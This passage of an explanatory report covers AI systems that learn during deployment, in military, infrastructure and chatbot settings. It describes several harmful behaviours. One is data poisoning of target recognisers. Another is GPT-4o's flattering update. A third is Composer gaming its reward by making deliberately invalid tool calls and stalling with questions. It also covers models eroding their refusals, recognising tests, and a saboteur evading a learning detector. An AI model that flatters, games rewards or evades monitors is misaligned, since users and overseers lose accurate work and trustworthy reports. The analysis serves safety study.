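| Target recognition | The threshold for calling an object a target | The recogniser, on newly labelled images |
| Drone flight | Control settings, after damage or in strong wind | The flight controller, on recorded flights |
| Electronic warfare | The choice of jamming signal, based on how the enemy's radar reacts | The program that identifies enemy signals |

Retraining between missions gives analysts time to check the labels and test the new version, but the weapon stays out of date until they finish. Learning during a mission avoids this delay but skips these checks. If a fleet of drones shares each update, a mistake in one update reaches every drone at once. EFF similarly warns that an attacker who takes control of one drone may be able to take control of all those that share its code.

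### Few labels, and an enemy who supplies some of the data

A target recogniser can improve only if someone finds out whether the objects it identified were really targets. Smoke, distance or enemy control of the ground may prevent this for days after a strike, or permanently. Suppose analysts check ten identifications and find that all were right. A recogniser with a true accuracy of 95% would produce that record 60% of the time, but one with an accuracy of 80% would produce it 11% of the time.

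The labels also come from an unrepresentative sample. If the recogniser picks out 50 of 1,000 vehicles and crews inspect only those 50, the other 950 get no labels. A tank the recogniser missed stays unlabelled, so retraining can't correct the miss.

EFF warns of "data poisoning", in which an adversary creates examples that make a system less accurate as it learns from them. This can work even if every label is correct. Suppose a recogniser treats a certain heat pattern as the sign of a missile launcher, because 90 of the last 100 vehicles with that pattern were launchers. The enemy then puts out 200 heated dummies. Analysts label them all correctly, and the share of launchers among objects with the pattern falls to 30%. After retraining, the recogniser gives the pattern much less weight, although every real launcher still has it. A locked recogniser would still have found the launchers,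 but it would also have sent missiles at the dummies, so locking the model may not solve the problem.

EFF advises militaries to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can influence the input, until researchers understand such attacks better. Taken literally, this rules out nearly every battlefield use, because an enemy controls how its own vehicles look. EFF largely accepts this and recommends using machine learning for logistics, equipment diagnostics and defensive cybersecurity instead. It also considers reinforcement learning in particular too unpredictable for military use. That judgement may be out of date, since EFF made it when the method's best-known successes were in games such as Go, but hostile data remains a problem however capable the learner is.

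When both sides learn, they form a single feedback loop. A radar that changes frequency to escape a jammer, and the jammer that tries to follow it, play much the same game as the fund that sells its shares in the morning or afternoon and the fund that guesses which. Simple learning rules circle the equilibrium of that game instead of settling. Gong and colleagues see a parallel with co-evolution, where adaptive systems reshape one another's feedback. Testing the radar against recordings of last month's jammer would not reveal the loop, because a recording does not react to what the radar does. The funds could not rely on recorded prices for the same reason.

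### The "flash war" argument

A flash war would be the military counterpart of the 2010 flash crash. Automated systems on two sides would react to each other and turn a minor incident into a major attack before anyone could stop it. EFF considers accidental escalation the greatest risk of military AI, because the interactions between opposing systems would be too complex to model. It points out that a single trader, working by hand, helped cause the trillion-dollar crash in 2010 among much larger automated systems.

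In a simple model of two opposing weapons systems, whether an incident escalates depends on how strongly each system responds to the other. Each action is rated on a scale where 1 is a warning shot and 100 is a large missile strike. Side A's system responds to every action with one 1.5 times as strong, and side B's system responds with one 0.6 times as strong. A full exchange multiplies the strength by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so incidents die out. If A's system then learns from exercises that stronger responses bring better results, and its factor rises to 1.8, the loop gain (the product of the two factors) becomes 1.08 and incidents grow, although B has changed nothing. A cannot discover this by testing its own system, because the gain also depends on B's factor, which B keeps secret.

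The table follows an incident that begins with a warning shot from B.

| A's factor | Time per exchange | Limit on automatic action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any | None | Dies out |
| 1.8 | 2 seconds | None | A's answer passes 100 in under two minutes |
| 1.8 | 1 hour | None | A's answer passes 100 after just over two days |
| 1.8 | 2 seconds | Nothing above 5 without approval | Stops after about 30 seconds and waits for a person |

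The gain therefore determines whether an incident grows, while speed and delegated authority determine how far it grows before a person can intervene. An officer who approves every recommended response slows the exchange but leaves the gain at 1.08. EFF accordingly recommends against both automation that removes people from decisions and automation that leaves them making choices shaped by an algorithm's recommendations.

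Much military thinking follows the American colonel John Boyd, who described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. If all else is equal, the side that completes the cycle faster wins. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) argues that this model puts too much weight on speed, because a commander must also judge when fighting is a proportionate response. A system optimised for quick decisions may fail to recognise an unexpected event and keep recommending actions at the same pace. The paper calls this the "fragility trap".

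As a remedy, Simpson and colleagues propose more learning, through a command system that is "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that gain strength from shocks. The system would record each shock, deliberately expose itself to small ones, and prepare for a worse shock than the last. The proposal also includes redundancy and rehearsal in simulation, which seem sensible, but its preference for overcompensation could strengthen the feedback loop between two opponents. If each side prepares for an attack 20% stronger than the other is currently prepared to deliver, the build-up grows by 20% with every reply and doubles after about four replies. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that a system can learn only from shocks it survives.

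The analogy with markets is imperfect. Trading programs all watch the same price and can trade again within a fraction of a second, whereas weapons run out of ammunition, may take minutes to arrive, and spend most of their time out of contact with the enemy. These limits might end a real exchange long before it reached 100. Automation could also calm a crisis, since intercepting a stray missile gives a government less reason to retaliate. And when a missile is seconds away, waiting for approval can leave no time to intercept it.

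On the other hand, EFF notes that people can generally recover from cascading failures in finance and communications, which may not be true of failures in weapons. In 2010 the exchanges could halt trading for everybody, but nobody can halt two hostile armies that way. The case for worrying about a flash war is that the mechanism is plausible and the result would be irreversible, not that one has already happened. The risk doesn't depend on learning, since two systems with fixed rules can also form a loop with a gain above 1. But if the systems learn, a loop that was stable when engineers last examined it may have become unstable since.

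### A detector that learns to overlook a fault

Infrastructure operators use learning systems to spot equipment that is about to fail. Suppose a water company fits a pump with a vibration sensor. Normal vibration differs between pumps and changes with the load and the season, so a detector keeps a running baseline. After each reading, it moves the baseline 5% of the way towards that reading. It raises an alarm if a reading is at least 3 units from the baseline.

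A bearing then begins to wear, and vibration rises by 0.1 units at every step. The gap $g_t$ between the reading and the baseline follows

$$g_{t+1} = 0.95\,g_t + 0.1,$$

and settles at $0.1/0.05 = 2$ units. No alarm ever sounds. After 100 steps the vibration has risen by 10 units and the baseline by about 8.

The detector is stable. Its loop gain is 0.95, and two copies with different baselines would converge if they received the same readings. It would pass a test for dynamic instability even as the pump moved steadily towards failure. In general, the gap settles at the drift per step divided by the learning fraction, so this detector can catch a steady drift only if the drift exceeds $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$ units a step. A saboteur who knew the learning fraction and the alarm threshold could damage the pump slowly enough to avoid detection.

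| What happens to the vibration | Baseline that learns | Locked baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wear adds 0.1 units a step | No alarm | Alarm at step 30 |
| Wear adds 0.2 units a step | Alarm at step 28, after a rise of 5.6 units | Alarm at step 15, after a rise of 3 units |
| A part breaks and adds 4 units at once | Alarm for six readings, then silence | Alarm until someone repairs it |
| The season adds a harmless 4 units over 100 steps | No alarm | False alarm at step 75 |

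The broken part may be the most worrying case in practice, because a technician who arrives after the sixth reading finds that the alarm has stopped and the pump seems to have recovered. If the detector didn't learn from readings that set off the alarm, the alarm would stay on. But this wouldn't help with slow wear, which never sets off the alarm.

Real readings also vary by chance. If their standard deviation is half a unit, about one in 40 would cross the alarm line once the gap had settled at 2. The pump would give occasional isolated alarms, which staff could easily dismiss. A more reliable check is to keep the original baseline and raise a separate, slower alarm when the learned one has moved too far from it. Someone must then decide whether wear or the weather caused the movement.

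*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), which concerns visual inspection in factories, lists tool degradation and changes in lighting, humidity and materials as reasons why a product's normal appearance shifts gradually. Some of these changes are harmless and others may be early signs of a fault, and measurements alone may not show which. According to the paper, existing datasets simulate sharp shifts between categories, so a method can do well on them without being tested on slow drift.

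*On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector that monitors machines through a microphone, adapts on the device itself, and uses a percentile as its alarm threshold. If such a threshold is continually recalculated from recent data to mark the highest 1% of scores, about 1% of readings will trigger an alarm whether the machine is healthy or failing.

### Has online learning destabilised a power grid?

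Generation must match demand on a power grid at every moment. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls, so controllers add power to bring it back. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists "online learning destabilizes grid frequency control" as an example of a failure in learning systems. Another list in the paper includes bidding agents that compete in an electricity market and destabilise the grid. The paper gives no place, date or source for either example, so both are illustrations of what could happen, not reports of incidents.

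The first illustration is at least plausible. Suppose that at each step a controller removes 60% of the frequency deviation it measured one step earlier. With that delay, it is stable as long as it removes less than 100%. Solar panels then replace half of the heavy spinning generators, whose momentum resists changes in frequency. The same action now moves the frequency twice as far, so the controller removes 120% and the swings in frequency grow.

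In this example, a *locked* controller became unstable because the grid changed around it. A learning controller that detected the stronger response could halve its action and return to 60%. But one that strengthened its action whenever deviations persisted would make the swings worse, much as the controllers did in Rohrs's counterexample. Whether learning helps depends on what the controller measures and which way it then adjusts.

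Engineers can sometimes prove that a learning controller is stable without knowing what it will learn. Let $g$ be the grid's response to one unit of action, which engineers know to lie between 0.5 and 2. Let the learner choose any action strength $h_t$ between 0.2 and 0.95. If measurements arrive without delay, the deviation $e_t$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - g h_t)\,e_t.$$

The product $g h_t$ always lies between 0.1 and 1.9, so the factor in brackets lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Each step therefore shrinks the deviation by at least a tenth, however the learner changes its setting within those limits, and after 44 steps less than 1% of it remains. The proof depends on its assumptions about $g$ and the delay. If measurements arrived one step late, for example, the upper limit on $h_t$ would have to be lowered to below 0.5, and perhaps further.

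### Forecasting demand

Electricity demand forecasts need updating when customers change their habits. *Bridging the Development–Production Gap in Industrial Energy Management Systems* examines a warehouse with solar panels, a battery and electric forklifts. It compares fixed forecasting models with versions that keep learning and replay old examples. Continued learning improved the results in periods when the warehouse's critical loads had changed.

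The study also found that a more accurate forecast did not always lead to a better charging schedule. For example, one forecast might be wrong by 2 kilowatts in each of four hours, while another is exactly right for three hours but 6 kilowatts too low in the fourth, when electricity is most expensive. The second has the smaller average error, 1.5 kilowatts instead of 2, but it may leave the warehouse's battery short in the most expensive hour. A system that accepts updates because they reduce the average error could therefore raise electricity costs even as its forecasts become more accurate.

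Forecasts can also alter demand. A utility that predicts an evening peak may raise its prices and so prevent the peak. The lower demand then distorts the model's next update, just as successful warnings distorted the sepsis alert's updates. This matters less when the model also receives the price as an input, because it can then learn how customers respond to price changes.

### Evidence that adaptation works

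Simulated plants provide some of the clearest evidence in favour of updating. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello, 2026) simulates a process that purifies methane by trapping carbon dioxide under pressure. A fast approximate model of the plant chose the operating settings. When the methane content of the incoming gas fell, the old settings would have given a product of about 77% purity. After retraining on new data, the model chose settings that gave about 90%. Purity was below the specification in only four of the 35 cycles simulated after the settings changed. The share of methane recovered fell by 2.3 percentage points.

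Retraining also helped in tests on records from a real factory process. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that without regular retraining, models deteriorated rapidly in practically all the scenarios tested. More frequent retraining almost always improved predictions, and the paper suggests, for example, retraining every five batches of material. But the tests used an existing dataset, so they left out the feedback loop that would arise if the factory adjusted its process in response to the predictions.

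*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) proposes to automate such retraining. Each week a program checks every facility and retrains its models if their performance has dropped, the equipment has changed or enough new data have accumulated. The program tests several candidates on past data, and only the one with the best score advances. This guards against obviously bad updates, but the best score is partly due to luck. If 20 equally good candidates have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be almost 1.9 points too high on average. The factory should evaluate the selected model on data that were not used to select it.

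*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a cooling-system model that never stops learning. It forecasts temperatures in a building's air-conditioning units, compares each forecast with the next measurement and takes one learning step before forecasting again. Five sets of checks stand between a sensor reading and the model's parameters. The first four deal with missing readings, values outside a permitted range, invalid numbers and oversized learning steps. The fifth includes locks, saved copies of the model and the ability to reject individual cycles. If the model fails, a chain of fixed rules can run the valves.

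These checks work well for broken sensors but much less well for slightly inaccurate ones. A thermometer that drifts by a tenth of a degree a week stays within its permitted range for a long time, and limiting the size of each step does not prevent many small steps in the same direction from adding up. The system also substitutes its own last forecast for a missing measurement. This is safer than entering a zero, but it compares the model with itself. Unless engineers exclude these substitutes from the error record, a failed sensor could make the model appear to be making no errors.

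The strongest evidence from live use comes from a Bosch production line. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes an assistant that answers maintenance questions by looking up past faults in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Changes accumulate in this database as Bosch extends it in response to feedback from its use. In eight months the assistant gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true error rate may be higher.

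This shows that a system with a growing store of knowledge can remain useful in a working factory for most of a year. It doesn't establish that the system is stable, because an error rate that held at 3.75% would give the same average as one that rose steadily from 1% to 6.5%. Having experts check a random sample of answers each month would distinguish the two.

### How a fault spreads between electricity and communications

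Electricity networks rely on communications to carry measurements and commands, and communications networks rely on electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that these two sectors often act as "escalation hubs", through which a fault in one system reaches many others, and that an AI failure could spread the same way.

Suppose 10 electrical substations fail. Most of the phone masts they supply have batteries, so only four lose power. Without signals from those four, operators and automatic controllers cannot monitor part of the grid and miss some overloads. On average, each lost mast leads to the loss of half a substation, so the first 10 failures cause two more. The loop gain is 0.2, and the cascade ends with about 12 or 13 substations out. A few hours later the batteries run flat. Ten failed substations now cut power to 24 masts, which leads to the loss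 of another 12 substations, and the gain is 1.2. The same network can contain a fault in the first hours and spread it later, so repair crews have limited time, which may not be obvious while the grid seems stable.

Cascades of this kind have happened without learning. EFF cites the Mirai malware, which in 2016 took over large numbers of home routers and video cameras and used them to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic. Services including PayPal and the BBC suffered a series of outages of roughly two hours each. The devices followed instructions and did not adapt. Sharma and Pursiainen offer a reasoned argument about AI but no data on incidents.

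Learning could still make recovery from a blackout harder. Suppose a forecaster estimates an area's demand at 100 units and moves 5% of the way towards each hourly reading. A partial blackout cuts consumption to 40 units for ten hours, and the estimate falls to 76. When the power returns, heaters and refrigerators start together and demand jumps to 130. The forecaster is now 54 units too low, whereas a locked one would have been 30 too low. Operators who relied on it might reconnect too many customers at once and cause a second failure. Suspending updates during a blackout would avoid the extra error, if the forecaster could tell a blackout from a real fall in demand.

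Sharma and Pursiainen recommend matching human control to the task. Automatic systems would balance loads within milliseconds, inside fixed safety limits, because people are too slow. Supervisors could override systems that handle routine operation and maintenance. Restoring service after a failure would require a person's approval, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits. Their scheme covers who may act, but operators also need to decide who may change the settings. A controller can respond in milliseconds without learning that quickly, so operators could keep automatic balancing on during an emergency and leave the controller's parameters unchanged until engineers have examined the records.

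## Language models and agents that change during use

The parameters of the language models behind the leading chatbots change only when the developer releases a new version. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reported that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and judged it still fairly far off. The essay also noted that developers disclose little about when they update their models, so outsiders depend on the companies' own accounts.

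Memory that lasts between sessions is already in wide use, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues.

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has the nearest thing to live learning in a widely used product. Its Tab model suggests code as people work and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Cursor does the same with Composer, a coding agent. Both are specialised models, so they don't contradict the essay's claim about frontier models.

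The table sorts the main public cases by the definitions used for the sepsis alert.

| System | What changes | How often | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Parameters | Five major updates in about a year | Periodic retraining |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Parameters | With each new model | Periodic retraining |
| Cursor's Composer | Parameters | As often as every five hours | Close to continuous learning |
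| Chatbots and agents with memory | Stored facts, notes and skills | Potentially in every session | Continuous learning with locked parameters |

### When users' approval becomes a reward

A single retraining can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

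OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

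A small change in the mix of rewards can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval makes up 25% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.85 to 0.825. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.83 to 0.82, and training then favours it whenever this choice comes up.

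OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, and the company went ahead. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and a model trained to win approval will probably be rated well even if it has other faults.

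After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This was periodic retraining, because people chose the rewards, reviewed the results and decided to release the new version. It was also a feedback loop, because the ratings came from ChatGPT users. OpenAI stopped the loop after one round, so the case doesn't show whether the flattery would have kept growing. It might have levelled off as users tired of it. It might also have kept growing if users who disliked it had left and the next round of ratings had come mostly from people who enjoyed it.

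### A habit that grew from version to version

In a more recent case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often over several versions, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A later analysis found that Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

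OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than other answers to the same problems. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in place, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of these answers became training examples, and training on them made the model still more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Further investigation also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

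This is perhaps the clearest public case of an unwanted behaviour growing over successive versions of a leading model, but it doesn't establish a loop gain above 1. In the rule $e_{t+1} = k e_t + b$, the reward supplies the fresh error $b$, and the reused examples contribute to the carry-over $k$. If $b = 1$ and the error starts at zero, the first three versions have errors of 1, 1.8 and 2.4 when $k = 0.8$, and 1, 2.1 and 3.3 when $k = 1.1$. The first series would level off at 5 and the second would keep growing, but three versions are too few to tell them apart if the measurements are at all noisy. OpenAI could have tested this by removing the reward while continuing to reuse the examples, but it sensibly filtered the examples too.

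The correction also came late. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the personality with that model, but the model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions. When a company starts training a new model before it understands the last one, its corrections arrive at least one version late, just as late labels delay corrections to a sepsis alert.

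Goblins in a chatbot's metaphors do little harm and are odd enough that people notice them. A slight tendency to overstate how certain a diagnosis is could spread in the same way and be much harder to spot.

### Retraining a coding model every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates Composer. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from people using the current version. It turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters and tests the result. If performance hasn't dropped significantly, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to 33 releases a week.

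Updating quickly helps here because the data come from the version that is learning from them, or from one very close to it. Learning from older data would be off-policy, which is one of the three ingredients of the deadly triad. Jackson and colleagues expect that this would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no results on code security. For Tab, Cursor reported in September 2025 that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Users benefited mainly from having fewer unwanted suggestions to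 ignore.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by deliberately making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written.

Arithmetic explains both exploits. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and a particular edit has a 30% chance of being good. Attempting it scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average. A broken command or a question scores 0, so either scores better than attempting the edit. Cursor began to count broken commands as failures. It caught the question-asking exploit by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate, which would otherwise have fallen steeply.

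Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want working code and react badly when they don't get it. Each attempt to cheat then serves as a bug report. This is convincing for broken code but less so for flattery, because users are bad at detecting an exploit that pleases them. The people who tried the updated GPT-4o seemed to like it.

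Composer fits the definition of a continuously learning system if each release only has to pass tests. If a person must also approve each release, it is being periodically retrained at very short intervals. Jackson and colleagues don't mention whether a person does. In either case, small losses could add up, as in the CHARTwatch simulation. A loss of 0.1% at each of 33 releases would total more than 3% in a week.

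Longer tasks may make the loop harder to keep stable. Users now react within about an hour, well before the next update. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. With an update every five hours, feedback on a twelve-hour task would arrive at least two updates late. By the formula for late labels, a simple learner would then be stable only if it corrected less than 61.8% of its error at each update. Composer's updates are probably much smaller than that, because its feedback is so noisy that learning from it requires large batches. But the safe limit falls as tasks get longer, unless Cursor also updates less often.

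### Agents that change through what they store

For agents that learn by storing text, the evidence of harm is strongest within single sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which language models became less accurate and less likely to refuse requests as conversations grew longer. They consider similar failures plausible for memory that lasts between sessions, but existing benchmarks for such memory cover only specific domains. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI saw some instances in which a user's stored memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

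Ordinary use could lead an agent into a bad habit by chance. Suppose an agent that handles payments starts with two notes in its memory, one to ask a manager before paying and one to pay at once. For each payment it picks a note at random, follows it, and saves another note of the same kind. The share of pay-at-once notes eventually settles at a level that depends largely on chance in the first few payments, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If a company runs many copies of this agent, about one in ten will end up paying at once more than 90% of the time, although neither habit had any advantage.

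A preference for quick results would make the outcome much less random. Suppose the agent saves a note every time it pays at once, but only half of the times it asks first, because those tasks take longer. Paying at once then gradually becomes the dominant habit in almost every copy of the agent. By the time an agent has 100 notes about paying at once, it typically has only about ten about asking first. Gong and colleagues describe a trick for getting round a permission check, which could spread through an agent's stored skills in the same way.

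The Oxford Martin essay treats memory as an easier problem than changed parameters because people can delete a harmful document. But no single note causes the payments agent's habit. Each note records a payment that went through, and the habit comes from the proportions of different kinds of notes. A company could still erase the whole memory, though it would lose everything useful the agent had learned.

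An attacker can also use a system's memory to change its behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone who sends a series of apparently harmless chemistry questions, each of which makes the system slightly more likely to answer dangerous ones. Their example of accidental change, also hypothetical, is a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. In an experiment with Pythia, the program for finding symptoms in doctors' notes, rewriting stored instructions caused large swings even though the parameters stayed fixed.

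### A model that edited its own parameters

Some researchers want models to take over more of their own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training examples and update instructions, then trained it on them. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT went further by having GPT-6 Astra directly edit the parameters of a much smaller model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the smaller model's parameters and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier human-led experiments of the same kind.

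Later that month, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model with 27 billion parameters, from the freely available Qwen3.5 family, had improved itself in this way. (Weights are the parameters that make up most of a neural network.) The model received its own parameters, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace that blocked all the usual training methods. It could run itself up to 20 times to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

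The model's main weakness was often failing to stop. It ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to new problems, in some cases after finding the right result. In one answer it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. This reduced unfinished answers to 26.1% and raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The edited model got 439 answers right that the original got wrong, and 182 wrong that the original got right.

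The table shows the eight sessions of the main experiment. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the researchers' software compared the edited and original models on 256 reserved practice problems.

| Session | Outcome | Change on the reserved problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit kept | | |
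| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the check | +0.2 points each | Not tested |
| 8 | Submitted | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

Accuracy rose with each of the three submitted edits, and Fan and colleagues write that over these sessions the model in use "only gets better". But the gains did not accumulate, because every session started again from the original parameters, as the paper's appendix states and The Rio Times pointed out. The edit from session 8 replaced the one from session 2. Three different results have a one in six chance of arriving in rising order, and in any other order accuracy would have fallen at some point.

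The check on reserved problems would not have prevented such a fall, because it compared each edit with the original model rather than the version in use. It was also unreliable for choosing the best edit. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 got the same result on the check, but one gained about half a point on new problems and the other 6.6 points. The check allowed only short answers, which may partly explain the difference.

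With this design, an error in one edit could not affect the next session, so there was no loop gain to measure. Fan and colleagues leave letting an edited model edit itself again to future work. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studies accumulation more directly, though with ordinary training, by following invented facts in Qwen3 models through 20 to 100 later additions. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but were much worse at using it. Training on varied restatements reduced this gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

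Smaller models from the Qwen3.5 family mostly damaged themselves. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its parameters, after which its score on its test problems fell from 40–50% to zero, but it withdrew its edits at the end of the session. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have revealed any loss.

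Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability of models to edit themselves emerges with size. The evidence is weak because each smaller model had only one session on its own parameters. The largest model also failed to find an edit worth keeping when it had the same limit on answer length as the smaller models. It succeeded only with a lower limit, which made each test faster and let it run more tests.

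In another experiment, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the largest model with random numbers, so that it could no longer solve any of the new problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the damaged part and limited its extreme values. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. But the undamaged model had also altered 19 healthy parts. Without those changes, the copy would have reached 55.0%.

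The work is a preprint, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every self-edited model before anyone uses it.

### Do safety evaluations expire?

Safety evaluators usually test one fixed version of a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the test results lose validity if the model keeps learning, because people then use later versions that nobody has tested. For example, a coding assistant might learn about attacks from the security researchers it helps and become more capable of harm than its evaluation suggested. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Continuous evaluation could make this worse, since the model would learn from the tests too.

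The essay's most detailed example concerns refusals. When the assistant refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and others are just annoyed. Most of them have legitimate reasons for asking, so giving in usually satisfies them. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Dangerous cases don't correct this, because a criminal who asks for malware and gets it is also satisfied.

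Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of dangerous requests at release, and each update cuts its current refusal rate by 1%. After 69 updates, or about two weeks at Composer's fastest pace, it would refuse only 45%. The assistant is still dynamically stable because its loop gain is 0.99, which is below 1, so any two copies would converge on never refusing. Adding safety training to every update keeps refusals high only if the training is strong enough. If it closes 1% of the gap back to 90% each time, refusals settle at 45%. To hold them at 80%, it would have to close 8% of the gap each time.

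The GPT-4o case supports part of this argument, since a reward based on approval made the model more eager to please. But OpenAI reported more flattery, not fewer refusals of dangerous requests. OpenAI had also evaluated the new version before releasing it, but the evaluations didn't measure flattery, so running them more often would not have caught the problem.

Composer changed in the opposite direction. When it asked questions to avoid risky edits, it became less willing to do what users wanted. Learning from live use can therefore make a model more or less compliant, depending on which mistakes the reward penalises.

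The goblin example supports a broader version of the argument, because rewarding one personality changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this with experiments in which training a model on one kind of misbehaviour made it misbehave more widely. Evaluators could easily miss such effects if they test only the skill that an update was meant to improve.

In the self-editing experiment, a single edit took one model's accuracy from 47.5% to zero, which shows that an evaluation can decay suddenly as well as gradually, as the essay's comparison to a half-life suggests. The experiment can't show what happens to refusals because, as The Rio Times notes, the paper measures only accuracy and whether answers finish. None of these cases includes a comparison of refusal rates before and after learning from live use, so it remains a plausible prediction that parameter updates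 erode refusals.

The essay applies its argument only to changes in parameters, not to changes in memory. This seems too narrow, because an evaluation of an agent with an empty memory may not hold after the agent has saved notes for a year. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the monitors for a deployed system can also become outdated. A monitor adjusted to the original version may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss new kinds of failure.

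Frequent retesting is feasible when all users share one model. Cursor can test every version of Composer because there are at most about 33 a week. But it is also exploring versions for particular organisations, and updating 1,000 of those at the same pace would require more than 33,000 tests a week. Memory increases the number of tests further, because each user's chatbot can be in a different state after every session. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a system after every change when it adapts this often and separately to each user.

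## Safeguards: testing updates, limiting change and rolling back

When all users share one version of a system, the operator can at least test each update before it takes effect. Such a test, called an update gate, can keep some bad updates from affecting the data used for later ones, but it does not make the learning rule stable.

### From proposal to release

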